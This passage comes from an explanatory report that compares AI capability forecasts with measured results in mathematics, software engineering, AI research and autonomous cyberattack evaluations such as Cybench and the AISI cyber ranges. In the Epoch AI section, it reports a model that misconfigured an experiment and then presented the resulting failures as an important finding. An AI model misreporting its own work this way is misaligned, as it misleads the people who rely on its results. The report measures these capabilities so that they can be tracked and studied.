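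|---|---|---|
| Match the best students in the Putnam, an American university contest | 2051 in the first survey, 2027 in the second | DeepSeek's model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper in November 2025. The best student had scored 90. |
| Prove new theorems as hard as those in top journals | 2066 in the first survey, 2037 in the second | 2026 |
| Score 90% or more on FrontierMath Tier 4 by the end of 2026 | 4% chance on Manifold at one stage | 97.6% in September 2026 |
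| Solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2026 | 10% chance, from superforecasters | Riemann hypothesis proved in November 2026 |

Not long before the proof, Tao had also speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. A single miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. But nearly all the large misses were in the same direction. The exceptions were short-range forecasts of scores that were already rising, such as Steinhardt's for 2023 and the median forecast for FrontierMath in a 2025 survey, which was within a point of the result. Forecasters did worst when they had to guess how much harder the next kind of problem would be for a machine.

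### Two objections

Sceptics often said that models had simply seen the test questions, and this was partly true of GSM8K. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote roughly a thousand new problems in the same style. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on these than on GSM8K, though the strongest models' scores hardly dropped.

FrontierMath raised the same suspicion because OpenAI had paid for it and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, along with their solutions. If that access explained the scores, OpenAI's models should have done better on those 28, but GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of them and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the problems OpenAI had access to and 42% of those withheld. Neither difference was large enough to rule out chance. Nobody could have leaked the solution to the invariant subspace problem, so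 by the end of 2026 leaks were no longer a strong objection to the general trend, though they could still explain a particular score.

A better objection was that olympiad problems are unlike research. They have known, short solutions that require no theory beyond what a keen pupil can learn. A researcher may not know whether a statement is true. In March 2026 Tao said mathematicians were fairly sure that the Riemann hypothesis would require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas.

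This objection was a poor forecast. The unit distance result came ten months after the olympiad gold medals, and the Riemann proof came six months after that. The objection may still be correct about what olympiad scores measure. Nobody yet understands the Riemann proof well enough to judge whether it contains the kind of new idea Tao described, and Alpöge supplied some of the direction himself. Mathematicians are also working through a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI, so people may have been close to a proof as well.

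### What still resists

GPT-6 Astra, the model that saturated Tier 4, fails at most open problems. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 of Erdős's unsolved problems for their interest and difficulty and gave five AI systems $300 of computation per problem. A solution had to be a complete proof or disproof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%). Epoch AI counts 652 of Erdős's 1,217 problems as still unsolved.

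Companies that announce a solved problem rarely say how many others they tried. This benchmark corrects for that bias because Adamczewski and Bloom fixed their list of problems in advance. Their budget was small, however, and a company that wants a famous result can spend far more than $300 on it. The best Tier 4 score was also only about 5% fourteen months before models saturated that tier, so treating a score of 3% as a sign of safety would be rash.

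People now have trouble keeping up with the results. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution. *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs* reports Alexander Gerko's worry that there are too few mathematicians to absorb what the models already produce. A checker can certify a proof without anyone learning why the theorem is true, and no program can easily check whether an explanation is good.

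Yudkowsky named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams thinks he may be right, but also that the ability to prove it may not extend far beyond fields such as mathematics and programming, so a model could settle great conjectures and still struggle to plan a wedding. The speed of progress in mathematics depended heavily on how easy it is to check answers, and wedding plans are harder to check. A proof of a great conjecture is therefore much better evidence about other tasks with reliable automatic checks than about AI ability in general.

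### The theorem forecasts of 1957 and 1960

Simon predicted that a computer would prove an important new theorem by 1967. If the unit distance result of May 2026 is the first that qualifies, it came 59 years late and more than 68 years after he made the prediction. A more generous standard would count 1996, when William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a question about the algebra of logic that had been open since the 1930s. That would make Simon 29 years late. Gelernter expected interesting theorems in number theory by 1963. Measured against the Riemann proof, his forecast was 63 years late, although computers had helped with narrower results before then.

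Like the early provers, EQP searched through consequences of its axioms using rules that people had written. If the Robbins conjecture counts as important, Simon's prediction came true, but later than he expected. The results of 2026 belong under "reached by another method". Claude and OpenAI's models propose steps and Lean checks them by fixed rules, much as the Logic Theorist proposed and checked steps when proving theorems from *Principia Mathematica*. But Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote their rules of thumb by hand, while the later models learned what to try from an enormous amount of text and from their own checked attempts. The 38 proofs of 1956 did not show that such learning would be necessary.

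## Software and AI research, from short tasks to measured acceleration, 2023 to 2026

Programmers can check much of their work automatically, as mathematicians can with a proof assistant, by writing tests that compare a program's behaviour with what they intended. In October 2023 Carlos Jimenez and colleagues at Princeton built SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 problems from 12 Python projects. In each problem, a model receives a project's code and a user's report of a fault or missing feature, and must change the code to address the report. The benchmark then runs tests that failed before the developers' own fix and passed after it, along with older tests that should still pass.

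When SWE-bench launched, the best model solved 2% of its problems. In 2024 OpenAI selected 500 problems with clear descriptions and fair tests to form SWE-bench Verified. Claude Fable 5 solved 95.5% of these in June 2026, according to Anthropic figures repeated by Tech Jack Solutions (2026). But an experienced engineer would need less than an hour for about nine in ten of the 500, so even a perfect score would not show how large a job a model could manage.

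### Measuring AI by the length of the task

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, wanted a scale that related to human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a human expert takes, though people often mistake it for the time the system spends working. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in ten minutes.

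METR calculates it in four steps:

1. People with relevant experience do the tasks against the clock. If several succeed, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which limits the effect of one very slow person. If nobody has completed the task under timed conditions, a researcher estimates its length.
2. The model attempts each task, usually eight times, and each attempt passes or fails.
3. METR fits a curve, p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), to the results. Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length for a person, and h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. A larger β means that success falls faster as tasks get longer.
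4. METR repeats this for models released in different years and fits a straight line to the logarithm of h against release date. The slope gives the time in which horizons double.

If a model's 50% time horizon h is 60 minutes and the slope β is 1, it succeeds at half of one-hour tasks, 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. If β is 0.5, the 50% horizon is still an hour but the 80% horizon is less than four minutes. The 80% figure is therefore more useful to someone who needs reliable work, although the 50% figure gets most of the attention.

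According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a summary for general readers, the best models in early 2025 almost always succeeded at tasks that took people less than four minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time at tasks that took more than about four hours. The length of tasks that models could complete at a given success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Forecasters could now extrapolate from six years of measurements to predict AI's ability to do longer tasks.

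### A steeper trend and too few long tasks

In January 2026 METR revised its set of tasks, increasing the total from 170 to 228, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1*. The number of tasks that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated how long the rest would take.

The revision also shortened the doubling time for models released since 2023 from 165 days to 131, which raises growth from about 4.6-fold a year to 6.9-fold. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The new estimates were mostly within the old margins of error, but extending the two trends for two years gives forecasts that differ by more than a factor of two.

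| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

METR had few tasks long enough to test Mythos Preview. Only five of its 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, and its 95% interval for the model's time horizon ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. Extending the trend from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview's release date, with a doubling time of 131 days, gives about 11 hours. METR's fit to models since 2024, with a doubling time of 89 days, gives about 15 hours. Both estimates are inside the interval, so the result cannot show which trend was right. In *Are the last 3 months the start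 of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) thought Mythos Preview might mark a further acceleration but noted that it was a single data point.

The newsletter Understanding AI had already described the same difficulty with Opus 4.6, which solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. METR examined how much that model's 12-hour figure depended on choices in the analysis. In one test, researchers replaced the model's real results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with perfect ones. Although this could only improve the model's results, its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours. Opus 4.6's occasional failures at very easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope more gently, which moved the 50% point to longer tasks. With those failures removed, the curve became steeper and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

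Excluding the publicly available tasks reduced the figure from 12 hours to about 7, almost entirely because of four machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. The human times are also uncertain. METR calculates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four.

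None of this casts doubt on the growth in time horizons from minutes to most of a working day. Epoch AI also found strong evidence of faster progress since 2023 in three of the four measures it examined, including time horizons. The best fit used one straight line for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and another for all other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Someone who had extended the original seven-month trend would have correctly predicted growth but expected it to come later than it did.

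### What 421 forecasters expected

In a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people forecast five benchmark scores and several effects of AI for 2025. AI Digest had recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results at the end of 2025.

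| Benchmark | Tasks | Score at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Faults and requests in Python projects | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Security competition puzzles | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple jobs on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics with checkable answers | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

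(The starting scores include results for OpenAI's o3, where there were any.)

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, even though the scores nearly doubled within the year. Epoch AI judged the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but the gap grew to nearly 13 points after it corrected the final score. Only the Cybench forecast was clearly wrong. Forecasters who expected human-level machines before 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, so agreement about next year's scores did little to settle when such machines would arrive.

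The forecasts of effects were less accurate. The survey used OpenAI's ratings of how much risk its models posed in four areas. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance of the same for model autonomy, and a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high. All three happened. If the forecasts had been right and the events independent, the chance of that was only about 12%. OpenAI dropped the fourth area, persuasion, from its framework. The ratings are the company's judgements about what its models might make possible, so they don't measure actual harm.

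Forecasters made their largest error on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. Even someone who started from $6.4 billion and expected revenue to triple, however, would have forecast only $19.2 billion. Forecasters overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

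Epoch AI suspects that people had less good data on effects than on scores. That is probably most of the explanation, and Russell and Norvig's chess forecast gave reason to expect it. However, policymakers usually want to know about the effects.

### Developers with and without AI

A randomised trial can measure uplift, which is how much better people do with an AI system than similar people do without one. METR ran one in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers and 246 real tasks from open-source projects that the developers had worked on for about five years on average. METR randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI tools. Most chose a code editor that ran Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

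The developers expected AI to cut their task time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact they took 19% longer when they could use it, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The tasks took about two hours on average, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon was about an hour. A model that could often do a well-defined one-hour task by itself therefore didn't help experts with two-hour tasks in large, familiar projects. The trial is poor evidence about beginners or new projects, because its participants knew their code extremely well and probably had the least to gain.

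METR started a second trial later in 2025, but AI use had become common enough to undermine its method. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the trial, because they didn't want to do that work without AI. As a result, the trial lacked the tasks most likely to show a speed-up. Some developers also ran several AI agents on different tasks at once, so METR couldn't tell how long each task took. METR's February 2026 update adds that a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may have changed who signed up. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much.

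Surveys are easier to run than trials. In METR's survey of May 2026, respondents estimated that their work was worth 1.3 times as much with AI as without it in March 2025, and twice as much in March 2026. METR asked about value as well as speed because people with AI take on jobs they would otherwise have skipped. If someone uses AI to make ten charts in an hour instead of a day, but only two were needed, they have saved much less than a day. Participants in the first trial were wrong even about the direction of the effect, which is a good reason to distrust the survey's exact numbers. The increase between the two years is more believable because it agrees with what developers in the second trial told METR.

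### Passing the tests and being accepted

Good scores did not lead to much time saved, partly because tests check only part of what a project needs. In summer 2025, METR reported running an AI agent on a few tasks from the first trial. The agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed a manual review. A reviewer also wants readable code, documentation, new tests, and a change that fits the rest of the project. In March 2026, METR also reported that many solutions that pass SWE-bench's tests would not be merged into the project's main code.

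Cognition, which sells a coding agent, built a benchmark called FrontierCode for this reason. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* reports that an earlier Opus model scored around 10% on the hardest part and Claude Fable 5 scored about 30%. It also reports that Cognition's engineers first suspected a bug, but found the same improvement in their own use. Claude Fable 5, which solved 95.5% of SWE-bench Verified in June 2026, therefore failed about 70% of these tasks. Some of that gap exists because the tasks are harder, and the source is a customer story published by the model's seller. Still, the threefold rise is evidence that the progress was not confined to passing tests, because FrontierCode was designed to penalize sloppy work.

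A broader test uses paid freelance projects and has people compare the AI's work with a professional's. When the benchmark came out, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5. This roughly sixfold rise is relevant to how fast AI is improving, but for whether it can replace freelancers now, the more relevant figure is that it still fails at about five projects in six.

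### Epoch AI's own work as a test

In 2026 Epoch AI began testing models on its staff's work, such as graphic design, data analysis and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, scored each result against the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of them on average. Hong and colleagues warn that this does not mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the models may have met the easier requirements, and every result would have needed revision or been discarded.

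In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit too low for the models it was studying, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. An automatic test would have had trouble catching this mistake, since the code ran and the numbers were correct.

In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer models met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, though the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the main findings.

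The result that AI failed every task is slightly misleading. Epoch AI had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and the staff now partly automate that step. A test that drops each task once AI can do it will always show AI failing at the rest. The 17-point gap between two models with similar benchmark results is harder to dismiss, and it directly measures how much the index leaves out.

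### AI research in miniature

Automating AI research is a dangerous capability because it could speed up the development of better AI systems. Other dangerous capabilities could then arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare for them.

RE-Bench, which Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR released in November 2024, was an early attempt to test how well AI agents can do AI research. It has seven problems, such as making a piece of code run faster on an AI chip or improving a small language model. On each problem, the starting code scores 0 and a strong human solution scores 1, but higher scores are possible. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts.

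The best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours per problem. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents wrote and tested ideas very quickly but gained much less from extra time. By the end of 2025 Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.13, above the strong human solutions, on the five problems it attempted. Epoch AI points out, however, that the problems are small and give quick feedback, while real AI research may involve millions of lines of code and many projects at once.

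*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tries to measure research taste separately from coding skill, which RE-Bench does not do. Research taste, as the paper uses the term, includes knowing which experiment to run next and what to conclude from it. The eight tasks include choosing training data and defending a model against hostile prompts. The model under test only describes experiments, and a fixed AI agent writes the code, runs it on a single chip and reports the results. Each run has 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

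Taste is measured by how much computation it saves. If an expert takes 40 hours to reach a score and a model takes 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about $280 a run, compared with more than $9,000 for a person. Multipliers doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that.

The quality of the final results, measured against the expert's, doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration. The two findings are compatible because scores in such work tend to rise quickly at first and then level off, so a model that finishes only a little ahead of the expert may have passed the expert's final score many hours earlier. Someone who saw only the three-month figure would imagine a much more dramatic change than someone who saw only the 14.6-month figure.

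Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in the models' work by having an AI model classify 540 submissions. None contained a component absent from the published literature. Neither did the human experts' submissions, so the tasks may not have required new ideas. The human experts were better at judging whether an improvement was real. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied by chance and then ignored improvements smaller than that, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

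Jaffe and Sherburn made four of the tasks more like ordinary research by hiding how they would be scored. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, either drop could be due to chance, but both were slightly more than half, which is relevant to whether clean tasks mislead forecasters.

Jaffe and Sherburn then put their three-month doubling time into an existing forecasting model. The median date for superintelligence moves from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the probability that better research taste alone sets off a self-sustaining acceleration rises from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation. It holds only if taste improves as fast in research on thousands of chips as it did on one, and as with the 1954 translation rules, nobody has run the experiment at the larger scale.

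### The measured acceleration at Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, METR looked for an acceleration in AI development inside Anthropic. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data on model performance, computing power, staffing and the use of AI, and interviewed about 15 employees. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

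METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in that earlier period, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR added that it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

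Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors were probably more important in late 2025. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up in the next year.

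Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

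Anthropic had published a lower estimate in the public version of an August report, which described the speed-up from AI as large but less than double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 2026 was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

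### Whether the small tasks predicted it

At least one dated forecast had made the connection in advance. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, AI assistance speeds up a leading company's algorithmic progress by 50% by early 2026. One of the methods used to set the scenario's dates was to estimate when AI would master RE-Bench, then add time for the differences between those problems and real research. If METR is right that the pace rose 1.9-fold and that AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it about 1.7-fold by October 2026. The two numbers measure slightly different things, but the forecast was much closer than any of Dostert's or Simon's.

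This agreement is partly circular. METR's estimate comes mostly from benchmark scores, so it shows that progress sped up on well-specified tasks, which small tasks should predict best. Evidence from outside the benchmarks is weaker. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In a July 2026 analysis, METR estimated from this that each researcher's output had more than doubled. In one of its formulas, if coding used to take half of a researcher's time, an eightfold increase in code multiplies total output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, which is doubtful when a model can produce a thousand unnecessary lines in a minute.

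Most of the direct comparisons support the view that clean tasks overstate AI ability. Developers were slower with a model that did well on hour-long tasks, maintainers would reject many solutions that pass SWE-bench, and Epoch AI's staff could hand over almost none of their work to AI. Understanding AI argues that METR's tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, unlike a lot of human work.

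People who think the trend was right can accept all of those results, because they believe messy work lowers performance but hardly affects its growth. If a model's time horizon on real work is only a fifth of its horizon on METR's tasks, and horizons double every 131 days, the real-work horizon would reach the earlier METR figure in about ten months, since a fivefold increase takes 2.3 doublings. Even a twentyfold gap would mean a delay of only about 19 months. The dispute therefore depends on whether the gap stays constant. It might, since an older and a newer model lost similar shares of their multipliers on TasteVal's hidden-score tasks, and success on freelance projects and FrontierCode has also risen quickly. But Epoch AI's comparison of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra shows that the gap can differ a great deal between models with the same benchmark results.

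The evidence supports extrapolating the trend for work whose results can be checked fairly quickly, which includes much of AI research. There are still hardly any measurements of how well AI chooses problems worth studying or comes up with new ideas, so there is little to extrapolate from. AI agents beat experts at two-hour versions of RE-Bench's problems only about two years before METR reported the acceleration. They did not pass the strong human solutions until the end of 2025, when the acceleration was just beginning, so a company that waited for that result before preparing would have had almost no warning.

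## Cyberattack, from practice puzzles to real software, 2024 to 2026

Breaking into a computer also gives quick feedback, because an attempt either works or fails. Researchers usually measure this skill in AI systems with capture-the-flag puzzles, which come from competitions for human security specialists. The organisers hide a short secret text, the flag, in a program or server with a deliberate weakness, and teams score by finding the flag.

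*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collected 40 puzzles from four professional-level competitions and recorded how long the first human team had taken to solve each one, from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Without hints, none of the eight language models tested solved a puzzle that had taken people longer than 11 minutes. Most attempts at the shorter puzzles succeeded, so human solving time was a good guide to how difficult a puzzle was for the models of 2024.

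Puzzles leave out much of a real attack. No defender watches for intruders or repairs the weakness partway through. The player also knows that a solution exists, whereas a real intruder may search for weeks and find nothing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that some puzzles are simple "toy" tasks and that each usually tests one skill, while a real attack may link several weaknesses. They still considered well-chosen puzzles effective proxies for real hacking.

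### Why forecasters expected 62%

The AI Digest survey's median forecast for the best Cybench score at the end of 2025 was 62%, 20 points too low. Epoch AI read a few dozen respondents' explanations and found two likely reasons for the low forecast.

Some respondents had made the mistake of reasoning from how hard the puzzles seemed instead of extending the trend in scores. Alexander suspected that respondents to the 2022 survey of AI researchers had done the same. Many also wrongly expected companies to keep quiet about high scores, because a model good at hacking puzzles would attract scrutiny. If a company did keep quiet, progress would look slower than it was to anyone relying on published results.

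Cybench did not stay useful for long. By April 2026, twenty months after its release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had essentially saturated it.

### Doubling times that kept getting shorter

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has its own puzzles at four levels of difficulty. Before April 2025, no model could complete any expert-level puzzle. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at that level, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

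The institute also calculates time horizons, as METR does for software, but uses the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 that was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated the horizon's doubling time at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. Over two years, the first rate would produce an 8-fold increase and the second a 34-fold increase.

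The shorter estimate was fairly robust. It stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out, and METR's results on software tasks gave a similar figure of 4.2 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. The institute could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, but either way, the November estimate was out of date within about five months.

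The recent figures are hard to interpret. The institute allows each model only 2.5 million tokens per task, so that it can compare new models with old ones. This limit understates what models can do with more tokens, but without it, recent models succeed too often for the institute to calculate a horizon. The suite also has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, the longest of them 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once the limit was removed. The institute had timed people on just over a third of its tasks and had few human times for the six longest. Its results could therefore show that the models had beaten the trend, but not by how much.

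### From puzzles to simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network where an attacker must link many steps across several machines. The institute's first one, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the steps form nine milestones, so a model that doesn't finish still gets credit for its progress. Models could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the limit on the puzzles.

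In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

Finishing a long attack depends heavily on reliability. If a model gets one try at each of the 32 steps, with the same chance of success every time, it needs a 96.3% chance per step to finish 3 of 10 attempts and a 98.4% chance to finish 6 of 10. In real attempts a model can retry a step, so it can finish with a lower success rate per try, but a small gain in reliability can still double the number of completed attacks. The average number of steps completed therefore gives earlier warning than the completion rate. Opus 4.6, for example, was already getting halfway although it never finished.

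The later version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes this range as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The earlier version had got stuck among the range's ordinary office computers, so its failure was little evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment.

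Both ranges start after the attacker has gained access to the network. They have no active defenders, and models are not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. The institute therefore concluded in April only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own. It did not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones, and it began building harder ranges to find out.

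### A network with no planted route

In December, the institute reported results for one better-protected network, a simulated research company called Zero Energy. It had built the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had helped review the defences. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no attack route deliberately built in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt.

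*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) adds that the models received only a goal. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier ranges. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Zero Energy was still easier than most real targets of its kind. The network was small and had no real users or cloud services. It had automatic protection software but no security team to respond, and the institute had turned off one Windows security feature for technical reasons. A configuration mistake let the models reach protected parts of the network without first taking over the machines on its edge. The institute had also disabled the models' safeguards against misuse.

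| Test | What the model attacks | What is missing | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 separate puzzles with planted weaknesses | Defenders, monitoring, long chains of steps | 82% at the end of 2025, near saturation by April 2026 |
| The Last Ones | A small company network, in 32 steps | First entry, defenders, any cost for setting off alarms | 6 of 10 attempts, spring 2026 |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system, in 7 steps | The same | 3 of 10 attempts, spring 2026 |
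| Zero Energy | A better-protected network with no planted route | A security team, cloud services, real users | Every completed run, December 2026 |

The configuration mistake makes the result weaker evidence about well-defended networks. But if all three models had the same advantage, the mistake can't explain why one always failed and the two newer ones always succeeded. Models completed this range about eight months after completing the first one.

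### Exploiting flaws and finding them

Ranges are still simulations, so real software is the more important test. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it withheld the model from general release because of its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to the model and up to $100 million in usage credits so that they could secure their own software. Some sceptics thought the company was exaggerating, pointing out that GPT-5.5 scored similarly on many tests and that its launch had caused no catastrophe.

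Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and distinguished finding a flaw in software from exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks of exploit development into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. If a company had allowed six months between an alert and the real ability, Mythos Preview alone could therefore have used up the whole safety buffer.

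Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had looked alike because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5 in ability, and because several benchmarks were too nearly saturated to separate the models. The gap became visible once researchers released harder tests.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear, partly because Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for it. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The increase may reflect a much better model, but also the far greater amount of searching that Glasswing paid for. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much on running them. The security company AISLE claimed that even some small models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview.

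The maintainers of curl, widely used and heavily checked software for transferring data, had already run other AI tools on their code. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that older AI tools were already very good, which is plausible, but even an excellent tool would find little in code with few flaws left. Mozilla, by contrast, rated the model as highly as elite human researchers. People have to check each report, so the model's most practical advantage may have been that it raised fewer false alarms overall and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

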